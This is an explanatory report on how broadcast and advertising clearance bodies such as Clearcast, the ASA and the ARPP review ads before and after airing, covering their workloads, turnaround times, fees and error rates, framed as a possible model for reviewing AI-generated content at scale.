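# Broadcast and advertising clearance as a model for reviewing AI-generated content at scale

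## How clearance works before an ad or programme is shown

In clearance, reviewers check an advertisement or programme against written rules before the public sees it, and can approve it, restrict it, ask for changes or refuse it. Commercial television has relied on clearance for most of its history. In Britain, a company called Clearcast checks commercials for ITV, Channel 4, Sky and other channels. Each American network has its own department for this, usually called standards and practices. In France, an industry body called the ARPP gives an opinion on television spots before they air. These are all clearance bodies, and the written rules each one applies are its code.

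AI systems now produce advertisements, articles and video faster than people can read or watch them. Whoever publishes that output has to decide who checks it, against which rules, and with what power to hold it back. Clearance bodies have long faced the same questions about material they did not make. Clearcast alone considered over 26,000 scripts and 103,000 filmed ads in 2025, according to its *About Clearance & Regulation*. Whether clearance bodies' methods could work for AI output depends on error rates, money, human attention and the procedure itself, much of which takes place well before anyone approves or rejects the material.

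Broadcasters began screening material largely to protect themselves. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Standards and Practices*, American stations used a scarce public resource and sent unrequested material into people's homes, so an offended audience might well demand government intervention. As early as 1921, engineers had an emergency switch for guests who strayed onto unsuitable topics, and the networks later kept an organist ready in a standby studio. By the late 1930s the networks had formal procedures for vetting advertisements, and after the National Association of Broadcasters' industry-wide code lapsed, they relied on their own written standards. *Explaining TV clearance* (Rijo, 2026) traces British clearance to the start of the country's commercial television, with the creation of ITV in 1955.

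### One commercial, from script to screen

In May 2021 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's began a television campaign with the line "Helping everyone eat better". In a guide for advertisers and agencies, Clearcast (2022) describes how the script was developed. The account promotes a paid advice service, so it is favourable, but it shows in detail what a clearance reader does.

One line in the scripts, "What's better for you is better for the planet too," raised two problems. An advertiser may make a general health claim for a food only if the European Food Safety Authority has authorised a specific claim for that food, and the authorised claim has to appear on screen. This ad featured several foods. The environmental claim also left out what the food was better than. After discussions with Clearcast's adviser, the agency, Wieden+Kennedy, narrowed the script to fruit and vegetables, and Clearcast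 agreed to treat "better for you" as a statement about eating five portions a day, not as a health claim for each item in shot. To support the environmental claim, the agency produced Carbon Trust research that compared the diet in the government's Eatwell Guide with the average diet. On-screen text showed where to find both sources.

With or without help bought in advance, an ad goes through a standard two-to-three-week procedure set out in Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*. The agency uploads a script with every spoken word, a description of the pictures and all on-screen text, together with evidence for its claims. Clearcast does not accept web links or press releases as evidence. Science-based claims need a structured dossier, and simpler claims need at least a document on the client's headed paper, signed by a senior person. Each agency has one named contact at Clearcast,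 who reads the script first and sends any advanced scientific or technical claim to a consultant, a part-time freelancer whose advice can add a week or more. Under the 2022 guide, a second member of staff then reads the script. Feedback usually arrives within three working days, and the agency revises and resubmits until the script passes.

The next stage is the rough cut, an unfinished edit of the film, which Clearcast recommends but does not require. At ten each morning, the clearance staff meet to watch the ads received over the previous day. They look for problems that could not be seen in the script and decide whether the film complies with the code.

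Some of the checks depend more on measurement than on judgement. On a high-definition picture, legal small print should be at least 30 lines high, or 26 on a plain block of colour, according to Clearcast's *Legal Supers*. It also has to stay on screen long enough to read. Clearcast's *Duration Of Hold Calculator* gives the example of a 16-word caption, which needs 8.2 seconds: 3.2 seconds for reading, at 0.2 seconds a word, 3 seconds for the viewer to notice the text, and 2 seconds added by a rule from March 2019. That is more than a quarter of a 30-second spot. Software tests the film for flashing images and regular patterns, which can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

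The third stage is review of the finished ad, which has a unique "clock number" that it keeps through transmission. The system checks sound, flashing and duration, and the agency's contact gives final approval, which the broadcasters can see. Approval of a rough cut doesn't guarantee approval of the finished ad, particularly if the film has changed since. An agency that has run out of time can pay for provisional clearance, which lets the ad run during the full review, but Clearcast can later overturn it.

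Approval often comes with conditions. Under Clearcast's *Timing Restrictions*, an ad with moderate innuendo may run only after 7.30pm, one with strong, repeated violence only after 9pm, and the strongest allowable material only after 11pm. Alcohol ads must be kept away from programmes likely to appeal to under-18s, whatever the ads contain. Clearcast's *NOG Appendix 4* gives the full list of restrictions, including two codes that end with the words "run with caution". One is for ads whose advertiser is unlikely to succeed in supporting its claims. The other is for ads where Clearcast found the evidence unsatisfactory and the advertiser has given its assurance instead. Both seem to apply to video on demand, where the advertiser, not the broadcaster, has to hold the evidence. The channel must decide for itself whether to show such an ad. Formally, it makes that decision with every restriction,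 because Clearcast's *Who We Are* describes them all as advisory notes.

An agency that disagrees with a decision can take it to a meeting of Clearcast's senior copy staff, and then to the Copy Committee. Broadcasters' representatives on the committee make the final decision, with observers present from the trade bodies for agencies and advertisers.

At each of these stages the reader is making a forecast, because no code can list every acceptable picture and phrase. Clearcast says its staff judge how they would defend an ad if somebody complained. A recent case shows how fine that judgement can be. Since October 2025 Clearcast has marked ads for "less healthy" foods as unfit for broadcast between 5.30am and 9pm. A commercial for the travel company On the Beach, which aired before 9pm, briefly showed a child taking a chocolate doughnut from an airport lounge buffet. Clearcast thought the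 ad was for holidays and lounge access, not doughnuts, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) agreed after a complaint, as Mondaq's *It's official, ASA rules that donor kebabs are not less healthy foods* reports.

The ASA, Britain's advertising self-regulator, is funded by an industry levy and applies the codes mainly by ruling on complaints after publication. Under its *Broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, staff close cases where they see no likely breach or where action would be disproportionate. They settle many others by giving advice or agreeing a change to the ad. In a formal investigation, Clearcast and the advertiser have five or seven working days to respond, and Clearcast explains why it approved the ad. Staff draft a recommendation, the parties comment on it, and a council of 12 decides the case. Two-thirds of the council's members have no background in advertising.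 The target is 60 working days for a standard case of harm or offence and 115 for a misleading claim, which is more than five months, so a campaign may well be over before the ruling. The ASA can suspend an ad in the meantime, but only in exceptional circumstances.

If the council finds a breach, Clearcast withdraws its approval and the ad comes off the air or moves to a later time. People complained that the environmental claims in the Sainsbury's campaign were misleading, but the ASA investigated and dismissed the complaints.

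### Who holds which power

Ofcom, the statutory communications regulator, licenses British broadcasters, whose licences require them to comply with the advertising code and the ASA's directions. Since 2004 Ofcom has contracted out most of the daily work of regulating broadcast advertising. Ofcom's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) describes the current arrangement, which runs to October 2034. The Broadcast Committee of Advertising Practice (BCAP), whose members come from advertisers, media owners, trade associations and the clearance bodies, writes the code for television and radio, and Ofcom must approve each change. The ASA decides complaints. It can order an ad off the air, but it cannot fine anyone and must refer the broadcaster to Ofcom for that. Ofcom can reprimand or fine the broadcaster or, as a last resort, revoke its licence. Ofcom still handles a few subjects itself, including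 political advertising.

Clearcast does not write rules, hear complaints from the public or punish anyone. ITV, Sky and Channel 4 own it and pay it to check ads on their behalf. Editorial responsibility, the liability of a named person or organisation for what appears, stays with the broadcaster. BCAP says in the compliance section of its code that copy clearance, content and scheduling are all "the ultimate responsibility of each broadcaster", and that a channel may still be in breach even if it follows a clearance body's scheduling warnings.

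In law Clearcast only gives advice, but the public does not see it that way. In November 2018 the supermarket chain Iceland announced that Clearcast had banned its Christmas advertisement, a Greenpeace film about orangutans and palm oil. Mundy, in *Clearcast's MD responds to coverage of decision*, answered that the issue was broadcasting law. The Copy Committee had concluded that the ad fell under the prohibition on political advertisers because Greenpeace had made it, and Clearcast objected to Iceland's phrase "advertising regulators". For an advertiser, though, Clearcast's advice differs little from a ban. A broadcaster that ignored it would have faced a complaint to the ASA and trouble with Ofcom, so an ad that Clearcast advises against does not go out, as Mondaq's *Iceland, orangutans and Clearcast* points out.

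Radio has a similar body, Radiocentre, but stations' own staff can clear some ads. Radiocentre must clear every ad in certain sensitive categories, such as gambling, alcohol, medical products, consumer credit and environmental claims, even if only one local station will carry it. National ads should also go to Radiocentre. Station staff can clear the rest. Radiocentre's approvals expire after six months, and the copy then has to be reviewed again.

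### American networks and the French ARPP

American networks have no shared clearance body. FindLaw's *I Have a Great Commercial, So Why Won't the Networks Air It?* describes how an advertiser deals with each network. Its authors questioned executives at ABC, CBS and NBC, but the article is undated and comes from the years when *NYPD Blue* was on air, so the details may have changed. The advertiser's agency sends storyboards to an editor at the network, who approves them subject to seeing the finished film, asks for changes, or asks for evidence. If the agency cannot supply the evidence or otherwise meet the objection, the network will not air the commercial.

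The guide's main advice is to find out what kind of objection the editor has. A legal objection leaves little room for argument, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising claims, expects advertisers to have proof of their claims before a commercial airs. An objection under the network's own policy is open to argument. Rich Gitter, then in charge of advertising standards at NBC, was most persuaded when an agency showed him actual commercials that proved a decision was inconsistent with earlier ones. Appeals go no further than the head of the clearance department. The decision rests on a private editor's judgement and a private company's guidelines, and another network may judge the same storyboard differently. The Association of National Advertisers' guide to clearance, which Rijo cites, warns of these differences and tells agencies to get every network's approval before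 production.

In the United States, rival advertisers also take part in clearance. In the early 1970s the Federal Trade Commission encouraged commercials that compared named products, and the networks responded by setting up court-like procedures to decide between advertisers who made conflicting claims. By the mid-1980s at least a quarter of commercials named a competitor, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications. A competitor is more likely to expose a weak claim than an editor working alone, because it knows the product and has a strong motive to look for flaws. These procedures don't address viewers' complaints about taste or breaches that harm no rival.

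Unlike Clearcast, the same departments also review programmes. In the mid-1980s network editors read the script of every episode of every series and reviewed the episode again as it was recorded. Later they stopped checking every episode of established series. Editors have tended to be stricter with commercials. Matthew Margo of CBS told FindLaw that this is because viewers choose a programme with some idea of what is in it, but commercials "arrive unannounced".

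The ARPP, France's advertising self-regulator, issues opinions on television spots before broadcast. Rijo reports that the scheme is voluntary and that each film must carry an identification card with its own code. The ARPP's opinions are closer to Clearcast's formally advisory role than to an American editor's refusal, although in Britain the licence gives Clearcast's advice its force.

### Review before publication, review after it, and advice

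Most British advertising outside broadcasting gets no clearance. A company can put up a poster or run an online ad without showing it to anyone first, and the ASA deals with it afterwards if someone complains or its own monitoring finds a problem. Before publication, the company may ask the Copy Advice team, which works alongside the ASA, whether the ad is likely to comply. The advice is confidential and not binding, unlike clearance, where a refusal has consequences. BCAP will likewise help a broadcaster interpret a rule for broadcast ads, but it does not clear individual ads, and its advice does not stop the ASA from investigating later.

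Video-on-demand ads come under the code for non-broadcast ads, so the broadcast rule on clearance does not apply to them, but channels have generally insisted on Clearcast approval anyway to protect their licences. Kerry Foods and Channel 4 went without it for a Cheestrings commercial in which a young girl dives head first into a shopping bag, and the ASA upheld a single complaint against the ad. *Cheesy ad side-stepped Clearcast but was strung up by the ASA*, a Mondaq article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, treats the case as a warning to advertisers who want to avoid Clearcast, and says Clearcast was unlikely to have approved the ad. This is a plausible guess, but the lawyers made it after the ruling.

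Online advertising systems let publishers choose whether an ad must be reviewed before it runs. In the ad server FreeWheel, Rijo explains, a publisher can require approval before an ad is delivered or choose a "permissive" level, at which the ad starts to run while its review is pending and stops only if a reviewer rejects it. At the permissive level, some people will see the ad before any reviewer does. Clearcast's provisional clearance carries a milder form of the same risk.

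### Missed breaches and wrongful refusals

A clearance body can make a mistake by approving an item that breaks the code (a missed breach) or by refusing or cutting one that complies (a wrongful refusal).

Clearcast missed a breach in a television ad for Sanex shower gel, seen in June 2025. The ad showed one black woman with red scratch marks and another covered in cracked, clay-like material, and then a white woman showering with the product. Clearcast defended its approval, arguing that the ad was inclusive, that the dryness was stylised and that the sequence showed a "before and after" effect. The ASA accepted that nobody had intended a racial message and that some viewers would not notice one. It still found that the sequence presented black skin as the problem and white skin as the improvement, and that this was likely to cause serious offence. A decision like this, that a published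 item broke the code, is called an upheld ruling. The people who cleared the ad had looked at the images but interpreted them differently from the ASA, so a second reviewer with the same outlook might also have missed the breach.

An upheld ruling is the best available sign that clearance missed a breach, but it is not proof, because the ASA can reverse it. The ASA once ruled against a television ad for Kellogg's Coco Pops Granola, which ran between episodes of a *Mr Bean* cartoon. The granola itself did not count as high in fat, salt or sugar, but the ASA reasoned that the ad promoted the Coco Pops brand, which had other products that did. Just Food reported that the ASA reversed its ruling after Kellogg's asked for an independent review.

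Wrongful refusals are harder to establish, and the best-known possible case is still disputed. SodaStream, which sells machines for making fizzy drinks at home, made a commercial in which rows of plastic bottles vanished each time someone pressed the machine's button. It submitted the finished film on 20 November 2012 without a script, according to FoodBev, and Clearcast rejected it two days later because it judged that the ad denigrated other soft drinks. The relevant rule, 3.42, forbids an ad to discredit or denigrate "another product, advertiser or ad". The law firm Osborne Clarke (2013) read this as protecting specific competitors and their products, whereas Clearcast had applied it to bottled drinks as a whole. The firm also noted that Clearcast's published guidance went further than the code. On that reading, the ad complied and Clearcast should have approved it. Clearcast's reading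 has some basis, since every bottle that vanished was some company's product, but it would create difficulties for any advertiser claiming that its product makes a whole category obsolete.

Nobody outside Clearcast ever settled the point. A viewer can complain to the ASA about an approved ad for free, but an advertiser whose ad never airs can't ask it for a ruling. SodaStream appealed within Clearcast and lost. According to The Drum's *SodaStream drops judicial review into Clearcast ban due to huge costs* (2013), it then considered seeking judicial review but gave up because of the cost. Breaches that Clearcast misses are recorded in public rulings, while ads it wrongly refuses are mostly just re-edited or never shown.

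## Operating records: how much reviewers handle and how they keep up

Clearance bodies publish little about the ads they refuse, but most count their work every year. These counts are hard to compare because a body can review the same commercial as a script, a rough cut and a finished film, and may review it again after each set of changes.

### What the yearly counts measure

In 2021 Clearcast considered more than 28,400 scripts and 57,800 films. It published a similar count for 2022 and continued the series in two later reviews, *All things ad clearance in 2023* (2024) and *2024*. Clearcast now gives the 2025 figures on its website.

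| Year | Scripts | Filmed ads seen | Films per script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 28,400 | over 57,800 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 25,076 | 55,445 | 2.2 |
| 2023 | 24,740 | 57,720 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 26,041 | 48,562 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | over 26,000 | over 103,000 | 4.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of films more than doubled while the number of scripts barely changed. Clearcast gives no reason. A boom in new campaigns is unlikely to be the cause, because it would have brought more scripts too. *New to TV advertising*, from Clearcast, explains that an agency must submit a script even when the ad already exists. Agencies may have made more versions of each ad, with different prices, dates or lengths, since every version needs its own clock number and its own check. But the ratio had stayed close to two films per script for four years, so doubling it in a single year would have required a very sudden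 change in agencies' habits.

A change in counting is a better explanation. Clearcast used to keep scripts and rough cuts in one system, CopyCentral, and finished ads in another, The Library, as it explained at the time. During 2024 it moved every stage into The Library. According to Clearcast, an agency whose rough cut fails the technical checks can now add the revised film to the same submission, so counting uploaded files would give a higher total than counting submissions. The move might also explain why the 2024 figure is the lowest of the five, if the count missed some films during the changeover.

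The films' running time is another reason to doubt that the 2025 figure of 103,000 is a count of separate commercials. Clearcast estimated that its staff watched 481 hours of advertising in 2023, assuming an average length of 30 seconds. Over about 250 working days, that is a little under two hours a day, which is plausible for a morning meeting. At the same average length, watching 103,000 commercials would take almost three and a half hours a day without a pause. Staff could split into groups, so this isn't conclusive, but the figure is more likely to be a count of files or viewings. The ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* still uses Clearcast's 2024 count in its review of 2025 rulings.

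The number of finished ads that pass is steadier. Clearcast cleared 30,501 for broadcast in 2022, according to The Drum's *Building trust in UK advertising*, and just over 30,000 in 2024. That means its staff watched about 1.8 films for each ad they cleared in 2022. Rijo quotes a Clearcast figure of more than 62,500 ads in a "typical year", which is higher than the table's figure for any year before 2025.

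Reviewers of radio and French television ads have similar workloads. According to Radiocentre's *The ASA report is out*, its clearance team reviewed 36,476 scripts in 2024, or nearly 150 every working day. In 2025 the ARPP gave 27,295 opinions on television and on-demand ads, of which 85.8% were favourable and about 3,900 were not. It also gave 32,153 pieces of advice on planned advertising in all media. Both totals were slightly down on 2024, a record year.

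The record for the American networks is older and vaguer. The Museum of Broadcast Communications reports clearance of more than 50,000 commercial announcements a year, in about 70 product categories, and says that by 1985 a traditional network had at least 80 people in its standards department. It does not give a year for the 50,000 figure or say whether one network handled them all.

### Output per person

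The ARPP's figures allow the clearest estimate of how much one person can handle. It issued 59,448 opinions and pieces of advice in 2025 with 27 permanent staff, an average of about 2,200 items per person, or ten per working day. In a seven-hour day, that is about 42 minutes per item. With a budget of €5 million, the average cost was about €84 per item.

These averages are rough and could be too low or too high. The 27 include managers and people who train advertisers, handle complaints or run the computer systems, so the lawyers who give the opinions must get through more than ten items a day. But the ARPP also had three apprentices and eight interns during the year. If all of them worked full time and did the same job, the average would fall to about seven. The total also counts every item equally, though advice on a poster may take far less work than an opinion on a film full of health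 claims.

Clearcast's output per head appears lower. Endole's *Clearcast Limited*, a company-data service's summary of its accounts, lists 75 employees and a turnover of £12.64 million for 2024. Scripts and films together come to about 1,000 per employee for that year, or between four and five per working day. But many of those employees don't review ads, because Clearcast also sells training, delivers finished ads to broadcasters and handles paperwork for agencies. Output per head also depends on the number of films counted. With the 2025 total and the same staff, it would rise to about 1,700 without anyone necessarily having worked faster.

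For an American network in the 1980s, 50,000 commercials divided among 80 people would be about 625 each, and the same people also read and watched every episode of every series. If the 50,000 covered all the networks together, each person would have reviewed fewer. None of these bodies reviews close to hundreds of items per person per day.

That becomes a serious problem at the scale of online advertising. The ASA's monitoring software, which looks for problem ads after publication, processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, up from 28 million in 2023, according to the ASA's *2025 objectives and KPIs*. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* rounds the 2025 figure to 60 million. At the ARPP's rate of 2,200 items per reviewer a year, reviewing 60 million ads would take about 27,000 reviewers, a thousand times the ARPP's permanent staff. At €84 an item, it would cost about €5 billion a year.

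Many online ads are a single picture and a line of text, which a reviewer could probably check much faster than a television commercial. Even at ten times the ARPP's rate, the job would take 2,700 people. A staff of 270 would have about 25 seconds for each ad, too little time to watch a standard commercial once or read any evidence.

### Turnaround times and what a faster answer costs

Advertisers care more about how long they wait than about output per reviewer. Clearcast's *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads* sets targets of giving feedback on 85% of scripts within three working days and approving or giving feedback on 95% of filmed ads within two. Clearcast said it met both targets in 2022.

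Clearcast's three-day target is for giving feedback on a script, not for approving it, and a new three days can begin when the agency sends the next draft. Clearcast therefore tells newcomers to allow at least two weeks for the script, and two or three working days for a film that matches it. The 15% of scripts outside the target tend to be complex, to concern heavily regulated products or to need an outside consultant, so the ads with the most to check also wait longest. Long teleshopping ads have their own schedule, with a response in six working days for those of three to five minutes and ten for anything longer.

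Radio is quicker, mainly because there is no film to check. Radiocentre aims to respond within 24 hours. In an undated account of its work, it said it approved about 94% of scripts in that time and 77% in under eight working hours. It was then handling about 2,500 scripts in a typical month, somewhat fewer than in 2024.

The Copy Advice team for non-broadcast ads is also fast. It answered 2,123 enquiries in the second half of 2025, about 17 per working day, and 99.2% of them within 24 hours against a target of 90%, according to the ASA's *Visual Reporting H2 2025*. The volume is small partly because consulting the team is voluntary.

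Advertisers can pay for faster review. Clearcast's *Rapid ad clearance for time-sensitive campaigns* lists a single fee of £660 plus VAT for feedback within 24 hours on each of the script, the rough cut and the finished ad. For £1,320 plus VAT, Clearcast will approve a finished ad within two hours if it has already approved the rough cut. Radiocentre says it charges its full members £100 a script and everyone else £300, before VAT, for a two-hour service, which is not available for ads that need a consultant.

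The money buys a place nearer the front of the queue. Oddly, Clearcast promises "guaranteed final approval" with its two-hour service, although an approved rough cut normally carries no such guarantee. The promise presumably depends on the film not having changed, in which case most of the remaining checks are technical.

The fast service is a substantial part of Clearcast's business and sped up 5,133 clearances in 2024. A few years after its launch, the service had a team of three, according to Clearcast's *Get the best out of Fast Track*, so the guarantee depends on a few people having spare time.

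### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why that spare time matters so much. In the simplest model, items arrive at random moments at an average rate of λ a day. A single reviewer takes them in order, spends a varying amount of time on each, and can finish μ a day on average. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from an item's arrival to its decision, in days, is

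W = 1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the reviewer can finish 100 items a day, at an average of 0.01 day each, and 90 arrive each day. Then W is 1/(100 − 90), or 0.1 day. The average number of items in the office is λ/(μ − λ), which is 90/10, or 9. On average, a new item therefore waits for nine others to be reviewed and then for its own review, and ten reviews at 0.01 day each take 0.1 day.

If 99 items arrive each day, the average number in the office rises to 99, and a new item takes a full day to get through. A 10% increase in load has made the delay ten times as long. At 100 arrivals a day the average never settles, and above 100 the backlog grows without limit. At 110, it grows by ten items a day and reaches 2,500 after a working year, which is 25 days' work for a reviewer who takes on nothing new.

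In the example with 90 arrivals, the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the time. This idle time provides room to handle the extra work that arrives on a busy morning. A manager might well see it as waste and fill it with more work, which would sharply increase the delay.

Real clearance offices have more than one reviewer, and their work arrives unevenly. Clearcast is busiest from September to December and at Easter. If the office in the example, which normally gets 90 items a day, gets 105 a day for eight weeks, it builds up a backlog of about 200. Clearing that backlog takes another four weeks at the normal rate, because the office can review only ten more items a day than it receives. An office with enough staff for its yearly average can therefore still be late for a quarter of the year.

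How an office divides its work also affects the wait. Clearcast gives each agency one named contact, which creates many small queues instead of a single large one. Suppose ten reviewers can each finish ten items a day and 90 items arrive daily. If each reviewer has a separate queue that receives nine items a day, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(10 − 9), or one day. If whoever is free takes the next item from a shared queue, the corresponding formula for ten reviewers gives about 0.17 day, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. Clearcast accepts some delay in return for a reviewer who knows the agency and its earlier ads. Colleagues cover for a contact who is away, so the agency's ads don't have to wait for that person to return.

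Paid fast tracks slow the ordinary queue if the same people serve both, since every item that moves forward pushes others back. They do no harm if the fees pay for extra reviewers or the price keeps demand low. Radiocentre's *Requesting Fast Track* says its fee is set to protect the normal 24-hour service. Clearcast's separate team also protects the ordinary queue, unless Clearcast simply moved reviewers over from it.

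Fixed meeting times delay some ads even when reviewers have spare capacity. An ad must reach Clearcast by midday to be included in the next morning's ten o'clock viewing. One that arrives at 11.55 waits about 22 hours, and one that arrives ten minutes later may wait almost two days. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ holds clearance meetings only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and its *Clearance Policy* asks for copy by five o'clock the day before, so an ad that misses Wednesday's deadline may have to wait until the following Tuesday. Group meetings let several people watch and argue about the same film, which is hard to do when ads are reviewed continuously, but they would be a poor way to review material that somebody wants to publish within minutes.

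### What keeps the load down

Clearance bodies keep up with their queues partly by settling problems in the script, before there is a film to review. Each script is an extra item to review, but catching a problem phrase at this stage saves the agency a re-edit or reshoot and saves the clearance staff a second viewing. Clearcast asks agencies for the approved script's submission number so that whoever reviews the film can concentrate on what has changed and what the pictures add.

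The ARPP works in a similar way. It gave 32,153 pieces of advice in 2025, of which 15,334 concerned audiovisual advertising. That is more than one for every two broadcast opinions. This advice may help explain why six in seven of the broadcast opinions were favourable, though only a comparison of ads with and without earlier advice could confirm it.

Clearcast also sells help at this stage to advertisers with difficult campaigns, through a service called Copy Development. It did 115 of these jobs in 2023, including 48 meetings with its consultants and two visits to film sets. Retailers and advertisers of cosmetics, gambling and alcohol used the service most. The number of jobs is small compared with almost 25,000 scripts, but a few difficult campaigns can take up much of a reviewer's week.

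Specialists see only a small share of the work. In 2022, 18 consultants gave Clearcast 594 consultations, most of them on cosmetics and skincare and the fewest on vacuum cleaners. If each consultation concerned a different script, about one script in 42 went to a specialist and ordinary staff handled the rest. This keeps costs down and spares most ads the slowest part of the process, since a consultant can add a week or more. But it depends on the first reader recognising which claims need a specialist.

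Reviewers can also reuse earlier work. An agency that wants to repeat a claim can give Clearcast the clock number of the earlier ad in which it was approved, and the reviewer can start from the evidence already on file. This saves only some of the work, because the claim may give a different impression in the new ad and evidence goes out of date.

Most people who submit ads have done it before. An agency that expects to submit another script next month has good reason to learn what Clearcast will accept and to attach the evidence the first time. Clearcast moved more than 6,000 registered users to its new system in 2024 and trained over 1,000 people in the industry that year, up from about 650 in 2021. The ARPP trained 4,149 people in 2025. Newcomers need more attention, and Clearcast has a helpdesk for them.

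Written guidance reaches many more people than individual advice can. According to its annual report, the ASA delivered 596,000 pieces of advice and training to businesses in 2025. If the Copy Advice team was as busy in the first half of the year as in the second, its individual answers made up less than 1% of that total. Most of the rest must be written guidance with many readers, or group training. Reading a guide takes much less effort than asking a reviewer, but nobody checks whether the reader has applied it correctly.

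Radiocentre limits its workload by letting station staff clear most local ads that fall outside its 14 special categories. A station that broadcasts a special-category ad without central approval risks an automatic ruling against it and, after repeated offences, referral to Ofcom. The categories are a crude guide to risk, since an ad for a local furniture shop can mislead people about its prices without falling into any of them, but they let the central team spend its time where breaches are likely to do the most harm.

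The ARPP's *Rapport d'activité 2025* describes a new platform that automates repetitive clerical tasks, such as preparing the title cards that go with an ad before broadcast.

Clearcast makes limited use of fees to manage its workload. Standard clearance is free for an ad that will run on its shareholders' channels, so an agency pays no more for sending in a careless script than a careful one. Clearcast may charge for some habits that waste its time. Its *Duplication of clocks* sets a possible fee of £250 plus VAT for each additional version of an ad that differs only cosmetically, for example in colour grading, voice-over artist or volume. A version with a new price, offer date or soundtrack is normally free. On the two-hour service, every version costs the full £1,320, and Clearcast's *Fast Track 2-Hour TVC* rules out a discount for a batch of similar ones.

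The £250 fee exists because even a small change needs a thorough review. Staff check each new version for flashing, small print and claims, and compare it with the script and earlier ads, because they can't otherwise know that only the colour has changed. Television advertisers seldom submit enough versions to strain this system, since each one costs money to edit and deliver, and airtime costs far more. Those expenses probably do more than any clearance fee to keep the queue short, but they largely disappear when software generates the versions. If Clearcast charged the fee on a thousand cosmetic variants of one commercial, the total would be £250,000, and a single reviewer working at the ARPP's average rate would need about five months to review them.

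## Rulings, surveys and independent ratings: how often cleared ads break the rules

Clearcast counts its scripts and films every year, but nobody has a full count of the rule-breaking ads it approves. The evidence comes from three kinds of source, and the results differ widely. Upheld rulings in recent years suggest that fewer than one in a thousand approved television ads broke the rules. In the ASA's own samples of alcohol ads, the figure was a few in a hundred. When researchers showed cleared alcohol ads to railway passengers, and later to outside experts, at least three-quarters of the ratings recorded a breach.

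### Complaints that the ASA upheld

The ASA regularly compares its rulings on broadcast ads with the advice that Clearcast and Radiocentre gave. In 2011 it upheld complaints against 76 television ads that Clearcast had approved, about 0.1% of the ads Clearcast saw. The figures below for later years come from the ASA and, for 2023 and 2024, from Clearcast.

| Year | TV rulings published | Upheld | Upheld as a share of films seen |
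|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61 | 33 | 0.05% |
| 2021 | 39 | 25 | 0.04% |
| 2023 | – | 19 | 0.03% |
| 2024 | – | 13 | 0.03% |
| 2025 | 21 | 15 | 0.03% |

The number of films seen is a poor denominator because it includes rough cuts and films that were never approved. Clearcast approved just over 30,000 ads in 2024, so the 13 upheld rulings come to about 0.04% of the ads that could have contained a missed breach. If the ASA had used Clearcast's much higher film count for 2025 instead of the 2024 count, the 2025 rate would have halved to 0.015% without any improvement in reviewing. Measured against 30,000 approved ads, the 2025 rate is 0.05%.

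In 2019, 2021 and 2025, the ASA and Clearcast disagreed most often about whether an ad was misleading. The ASA counts this separately from a lack of evidence. An advertiser can have good evidence for every sentence and still leave viewers with a false impression. But only 15% of the broadcast complaints in the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* concerned misleading ads, while 26% concerned offence and 43% raised no issue under the code. Viewers may never find out that a claim was false, though they notice at once when an ad is offensive.

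The radio figures are similarly low. Radiocentre reports six upheld rulings for 36,476 scripts in 2024, or 0.016%. There were six more in 2025, four for misleading impressions and two for insufficient evidence. In 2021 there were three, and the ASA considered two of those ads irresponsible and none misleading. With so few cases, the mix of reasons can change completely from year to year.

The fall in upheld television rulings may have more to do with changes at the ASA than with better clearance by Clearcast. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of rulings fell by two-thirds while the share upheld rose from 54% to 71%, as one would expect if the ASA had taken up fewer cases and chosen stronger ones. According to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*, work on complaints fell from 67% of the ASA's resources in 2012 to 38% by the end of 2025, while monitoring and other work that the ASA starts itself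 grew from 5% to 45%. Viewers kept complaining, and television complaints rose by 22% in 2025, to 15,137, although they concerned slightly fewer ads than the year before.

Upheld rulings also leave out the cases that the ASA settles informally. The ASA's *2024 Complaints cases in context* lists 16 broadcast cases upheld after a formal investigation, and another 72 in which the ASA secured some action without one. In 2025 the numbers were 28 and 30. These case counts do not exactly match the counts of published rulings. Some of the informal cases may have involved trivial faults, but in 2024 the ASA took action in more than five times as many cases as it formally upheld.

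There is less reason to worry that many upheld rulings are wrong. According to Lewis Silkin, the ASA's independent reviewer received 18 requests to reopen cases across all media in 2024 and sent one back to the council. Advertisers who lose have a strong motive to request a review, though some may not bother if the campaign has already finished.

### When the regulator takes its own sample

A regulator can also collect ads and check them without waiting for a complaint. The ASA did this after it tightened the alcohol rules in October 2005. For its *Alcohol Survey 2006*, staff gathered the alcohol ads that appeared in newspapers and magazines, on posters and on 87 television channels between 1 and 24 December. These included 63 television ads, excluding duplicates. Staff picked out nine that might break the code. Several executives then examined the nine and decided that three did, a compliance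 rate of 95%. They recorded the other six as "questionable", which counted as compliant in the headline figure. If all nine had counted as breaches, compliance would have been 86%.

The ASA's *Alcohol Advertising Survey 2007* repeated the exercise a year later and found two breaches among 74 television ads. It was designed to catch only what the staff considered obvious breaches. An ad failed if every member of a panel of experienced executives agreed that it broke the code. If they disagreed, the ad went to a second panel, made up of industry experts. This panel reviewed seven ads across all media and failed one.

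Together the two surveys found five breaches in 137 cleared television ads, or 3.6%. If these were a random sample of alcohol ads, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. Even the bottom of that range is about 20 times the rate of upheld rulings in 2025.

The 2007 survey also shows that complaints can be of little help in finding such ads. During the sample period the public sent the ASA 42 complaints about alcohol ads. The ASA rejected 41, and the other duplicated a complaint it already had. Three-quarters of the complainants objected that an ad was offensive, and most did not mention the kinds of problem that the ASA's staff had found. In one of the two television ads that failed, stylish people arrived somewhere at sunrise, went sailing by day and were at a party by evening. The staff concluded that this implied immoderate drinking, but a viewer would have to work out how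 much time the ad covered to object on that ground.

In the same two surveys, 17 of the 524 press, poster and online ads broke the rules, a rate of 3.2%. These ads need no clearance, but the television ads, which must be cleared, did no better. This doesn't prove that clearance achieved nothing, because a television ad with characters and a story has more ways to break an alcohol rule than a picture of a bottle, and the drinks companies may have taken advice on their posters too.

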